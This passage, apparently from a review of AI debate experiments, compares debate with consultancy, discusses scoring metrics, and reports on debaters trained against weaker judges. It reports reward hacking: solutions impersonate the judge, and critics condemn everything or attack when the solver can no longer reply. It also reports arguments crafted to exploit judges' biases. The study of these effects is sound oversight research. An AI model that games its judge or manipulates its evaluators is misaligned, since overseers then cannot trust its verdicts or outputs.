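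Kenton and colleagues reused their assigned consultancies, keeping those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. These consultants had therefore not learned to choose whatever answer would convince the judge. In a discussion with Kenton and colleagues, Roger asked whether an AI trained to be as convincing as possible would still do best by defending the answer it believes, which can't be determined from experiments with prompted models.

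An experiment can include both baselines by crossing the number of speakers (one or two) with how answers are selected (assigned or chosen). Researchers should report accuracy separately for right and wrong choices, since overall accuracy depends on how often the model chooses correctly.

### Extra information, text and computation

Even with a fair consultant, debate may help only by giving the judge facts it could not otherwise see. Kenton and colleagues tested this on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Debate beat consultancy with assigned answers on every task, but it reliably beat the judge alone only on tasks where the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Even on those tasks, the weakest judge gained nothing from debate, and every judge did better reading the article than judging a debate about it.

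On text questions where nothing was hidden, such as mathematics and logic, only one of the four judges, GPT-3.5, was significantly more accurate with debate than alone (p = 0.037). Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and the other two were less accurate with debate. Experiments with newer models still need a judge-alone condition, because without one, an advantage for debate over consultancy could mean that debate improves the judge's accuracy or that consultancy reduces it.

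Arnesen and colleagues' double consultancy separates the effect of giving the judge information from both sides from the effect of the debaters' replies to each other. They also tested a protocol between double and ordinary consultancy. The accuracies are averages over debaters or consultants at different stages of training.

| Protocol | Accuracy | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | A case for one answer |
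| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | A separate verdict on the case for each answer, then an average |
| Double consultancy | 75% | Both cases in front of the judge together |
| Debate | 77% | Replies to the opponent, and models trained to debate |

The last two points could be due to the protocol or to training, because the debaters had trained for debate and the consultants for consultancy. In a further test, one-round debates, in which neither side could respond to the other, led to equally accurate verdicts, which suggests that replies were not the reason.

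Experiments with hidden texts would benefit from an extra condition in which the judge sees the debaters' quotations without their arguments. If accuracy were barely lower than in the full debate, debate would be helping the judge mainly by finding evidence.

Equal word limits, like those in Khan and colleagues' experiments, control how much the judge reads but not how much computation produced the text. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions to each problem, with critiques and rebuttals, and a weaker judge scored the solutions. The researchers measured how often the highest-scoring solutions were correct. Adding a critic could have helped just by adding text, so they also let the solver think for as long as the longest transcript with a critique and a rebuttal. Debate still did better on programming problems (LiveCodeBench)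 and visual puzzles (ARC-AGI), but the extra thinking helped more on formal proofs (miniF2F-Lean). The main experiment used only 28 problems across the three domains, so the difference between domains needs confirmation.

Experimenters can also use the computation to run a second consultant. Elasky and colleagues tried this on programming problems, and it did not close the gap with debate.

### A change in how often judges say "correct"

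When a judge must accept or reject a proposed answer, a protocol can change the score without improving the judge's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. A consultant's confident defence may make the judge accept more answers, both good and bad, and a critic may make the judge reject more of both. Whether this raises or lowers the score depends on the proportion of good answers and on how the score is calculated.

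The table shows judges who guess at random but differ in how often they say "correct". Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers the judge rejects.

| Answers that are correct | Judge says "correct" | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% of the time | 50% | 40% | 50% |
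| 70% | 50% of the time | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% of the time | 66% | 47% | 50% |

Macro-F1 removes the reward that accuracy gives for accepting nearly every answer, but it penalises a judge for doing so when half the answers are correct. If a judge guessed "correct" half the time after debate and 90% of the time after consultancy, debate would score about 10 points higher on macro-F1, even though the judge was guessing under both protocols.

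A judge who guesses has an expected balanced accuracy of 50% however often they accept answers, but a skilled judge's balanced accuracy can change with how readily they accept. Suppose correct answers look better to a judge than wrong ones by 1.5 standard deviations on average. With a neutral threshold, the judge accepts 77% of correct answers and rejects 77% of wrong ones. A more lenient judge with the same ability might accept 95% of correct answers but reject only 44% of wrong ones, which lowers balanced accuracy from 77% to 70%. If judges report probabilities, experimenters can instead use the area under the ROC curve, which is how often a random correct answer receives a higher probability than a random wrong one. It doesn't depend on the judge's threshold.

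Separate error rates for wrong and correct answers also help show whether debate merely made judges stricter. In Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers with debate, but rejected almost the same share of correct ones. If they had only become stricter, they would have rejected more correct answers too.

### Does honesty pay?

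Accuracy measures whether the judge ends up with the right answer. A developer who plans to reward debaters with the judge's verdicts has a different concern: whether an AI earns more by telling the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measure this with the *agent score difference*,

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the AI's answer when the AI defends the correct answer, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to it when the AI defends the wrong one. They come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1.

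Suppose a judge assigns probability 0.8 to an honest consultant's answer and 0.6 to a dishonest one's. The judge sides with both, so accuracy with assigned answers is 50%. But the agent score difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, so the consultant scores higher by being honest.

The opposite can happen with a judge who always believes an AI that chooses its own answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be just as accurate. But the agent score difference would be zero, because the AI would get the same score whether its answer was right or wrong.

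Logarithms go to infinity when a probability is zero, so the experiments use a version based on the Brier score. It simplifies to 2 × [p(true) − p(false)], with a maximum of 2. The table shows the results on 100 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | p(true) − p(false) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
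| One-sided argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

For the judge alone, the score measures how much an AI would gain by agreeing with what the judge already believed. Debate beat consultancy by about 1.05 but beat the judge alone by only about 0.15, so most of the gap between debate and consultancy comes from how badly consultancy did. The one-sided argument did far better than consultancy, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues take as a sign that questioning the consultant made this judge easier to manipulate. However, the two kinds of advocate were given different instructions. The consultant's prompt said that it didn't matter whether its arguments were correct, which may explain part of the gap.

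With more than one judge, the analyst can estimate how far such results apply to other judges by calculating the score for each judge and question and using it as the outcome in place of accuracy. An average can still obscure rare questions on which a debater gains a lot by lying, so the lowest scores are worth examining separately.

### Debaters that have trained against the judge

Most results so far come from people or prompted AI models. Training debaters rewards any argument that persuades the judge, including those that exploit the judge's mistakes, so variance components measured before training may not apply afterward.

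Arnesen and colleagues tested whether the persuasiveness their models gained in training carried over to a judge not used in training. Win rates with the training judge and the new judge had a correlation of 0.98 across versions of the debater saved during training, but only 0.51 across versions of the consultant. Training apparently taught consultants what worked on one particular judge, which would make the interaction between judge and debater larger than it was before training.

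*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tracks a judge's performance throughout training. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve competition maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge was not trained. In the baseline, it read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which earned the remaining share. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results, except in a third condition, where they trained the model directly on the key.

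| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key instead of a judge | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the answer key. The larger difference appeared later in training. In the baseline, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer.

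Some of that stability could come from slower learning. Debate training used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. A baseline with the same learning rate and the same number of solution updates would rule this out.

The value of an extra round also depended on the judge, which an experiment with only one judge could not have shown. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, letting the solver reply to the critic didn't help. It did help when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words.

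Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, used debate to train Qwen3-30B models, with Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge. Solutions became more accurate during training, and improved more than with consultancy. But in four-turn debates, the judge's verdicts deteriorated sharply after the first 50 steps, because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and sometimes to agree at first and attack in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Because training made solutions more accurate but verdicts less accurate, experimenters need to decide in advance which outcome they care about.

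Word limits on the critic may explain why the two studies disagree about the judge. In early runs of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* without a word limit, the critic wrote more and more and won on almost all problems. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. But the two studies also differed in their models, judges, problems and training methods, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the word limit, whereas a single study that varied only the limit could.

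Training runs are another source of variation. Two runs with the same protocol can produce different results because of random choices during training, and those choices affect every debate by the trained model. Runs are nested within protocols, so thousands of verdicts on one trained model per protocol still give only one observation of each protocol. If final accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, two single runs will typically differ by about 2.8 points by chance, more than debate's 2.1-point advantage in the table. Wells and colleagues had one run per condition and present their results as preliminary. The table's figures pool several experiments, which reduces the problem.

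The safest design is to train several models under each protocol, save versions at regular intervals, and have the same panel judge all of them. The panel should include the judge that supplied the rewards and others that did not. The analyst can then see whether the components change during training, and whether any gain holds for judges the debaters never trained against.

Arcadia Alignment's method is a first check that takes fewer resources. It chooses the best of many samples, which imitates some of the pressure of training without changing the model. On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Choosing the strongest critiques as well made almost no difference. But the method can only find arguments the model already produces occasionally, whereas training can lead it to produce new ones.

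### Mistakes that every judge makes

The judge component measures how much judges differ, so it doesn't change when something affects them all equally. Suppose three judges are right in 70%, 75% and 80% of debates. If dishonest debaters start using impressive jargon and every judge's accuracy drops by 9 points, to 61%, 66% and 71%, the mean falls from 75% to 66% but the variance between judges stays the same.

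In the full model, none of the loss enters J. If it affects every protocol, it lowers the overall mean μ. If it occurs only in debate, it changes P, the difference the experiment is meant to measure. If it occurs only on technical questions, it enters Q or PQ and looks like question difficulty. Adding similar judges doesn't remove the loss, even if they agree.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked for such mistakes directly. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had AI models debate whether the culprit or an innocent suspect was guilty. They then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a human weakness and left the other side's unchanged. The rewritten arguments were longer, used jargon, contained logical fallacies, or exploited people's tendency to stick with the first information they receive. They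 applied each manipulation to the correct side in some transcripts and to the incorrect side in others. Including the original debates, there were 68 transcripts, and each of the 369 participants judged one.

On average, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). The estimates for the four types ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was significant on its own. The data are not enough to tell whether one type works better than another.

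Comparing average accuracy with and without manipulation would have missed the effect, because a manipulation raises accuracy when it helps the honest side and lowers it by about as much when it helps the dishonest side. Liu and colleagues instead recorded which side used the manipulation and estimated how far verdicts moved towards that side. The effects may also cancel in practice if both debaters use such tricks equally well, but this isn't guaranteed.

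The size of the effect is less certain than the interval suggests. Before the experiment, the researchers tested each manipulated transcript on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The result therefore applies to manipulations that had already worked on an AI. Their statistical model also has no term for the story or the transcript, although all the verdicts come from four stories.

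The shortage of stories matters most for another finding, on speaking order. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order never changed within a story, so this compares two stories with two others. The first speaker won about 60% of the time in both pairs of stories, which may mean that speaking first helps or that the first speakers happened to have better cases. Running each story in both orders would separate these explanations.

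Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the others (48% against 63%). Recognising a trick may make judges less likely to be persuaded by it. But participants were asked to identify the manipulated side after giving their verdict, so those who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Warning a random half of the judges beforehand would test the first explanation.

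Liu and colleagues tested only debates, so their result doesn't show whether consultancy is more or less vulnerable. To compare the two, experimenters can treat the manipulation as a fixed factor and cross it with the protocol and the side that uses it. If jargon moved verdicts by 9 points in consultancy and 3 in debate, the opponent's replies would be a plausible explanation for the difference. If it moved them by 9 points in both, debate would offer no protection against jargon, even if its verdicts were accurate on average.
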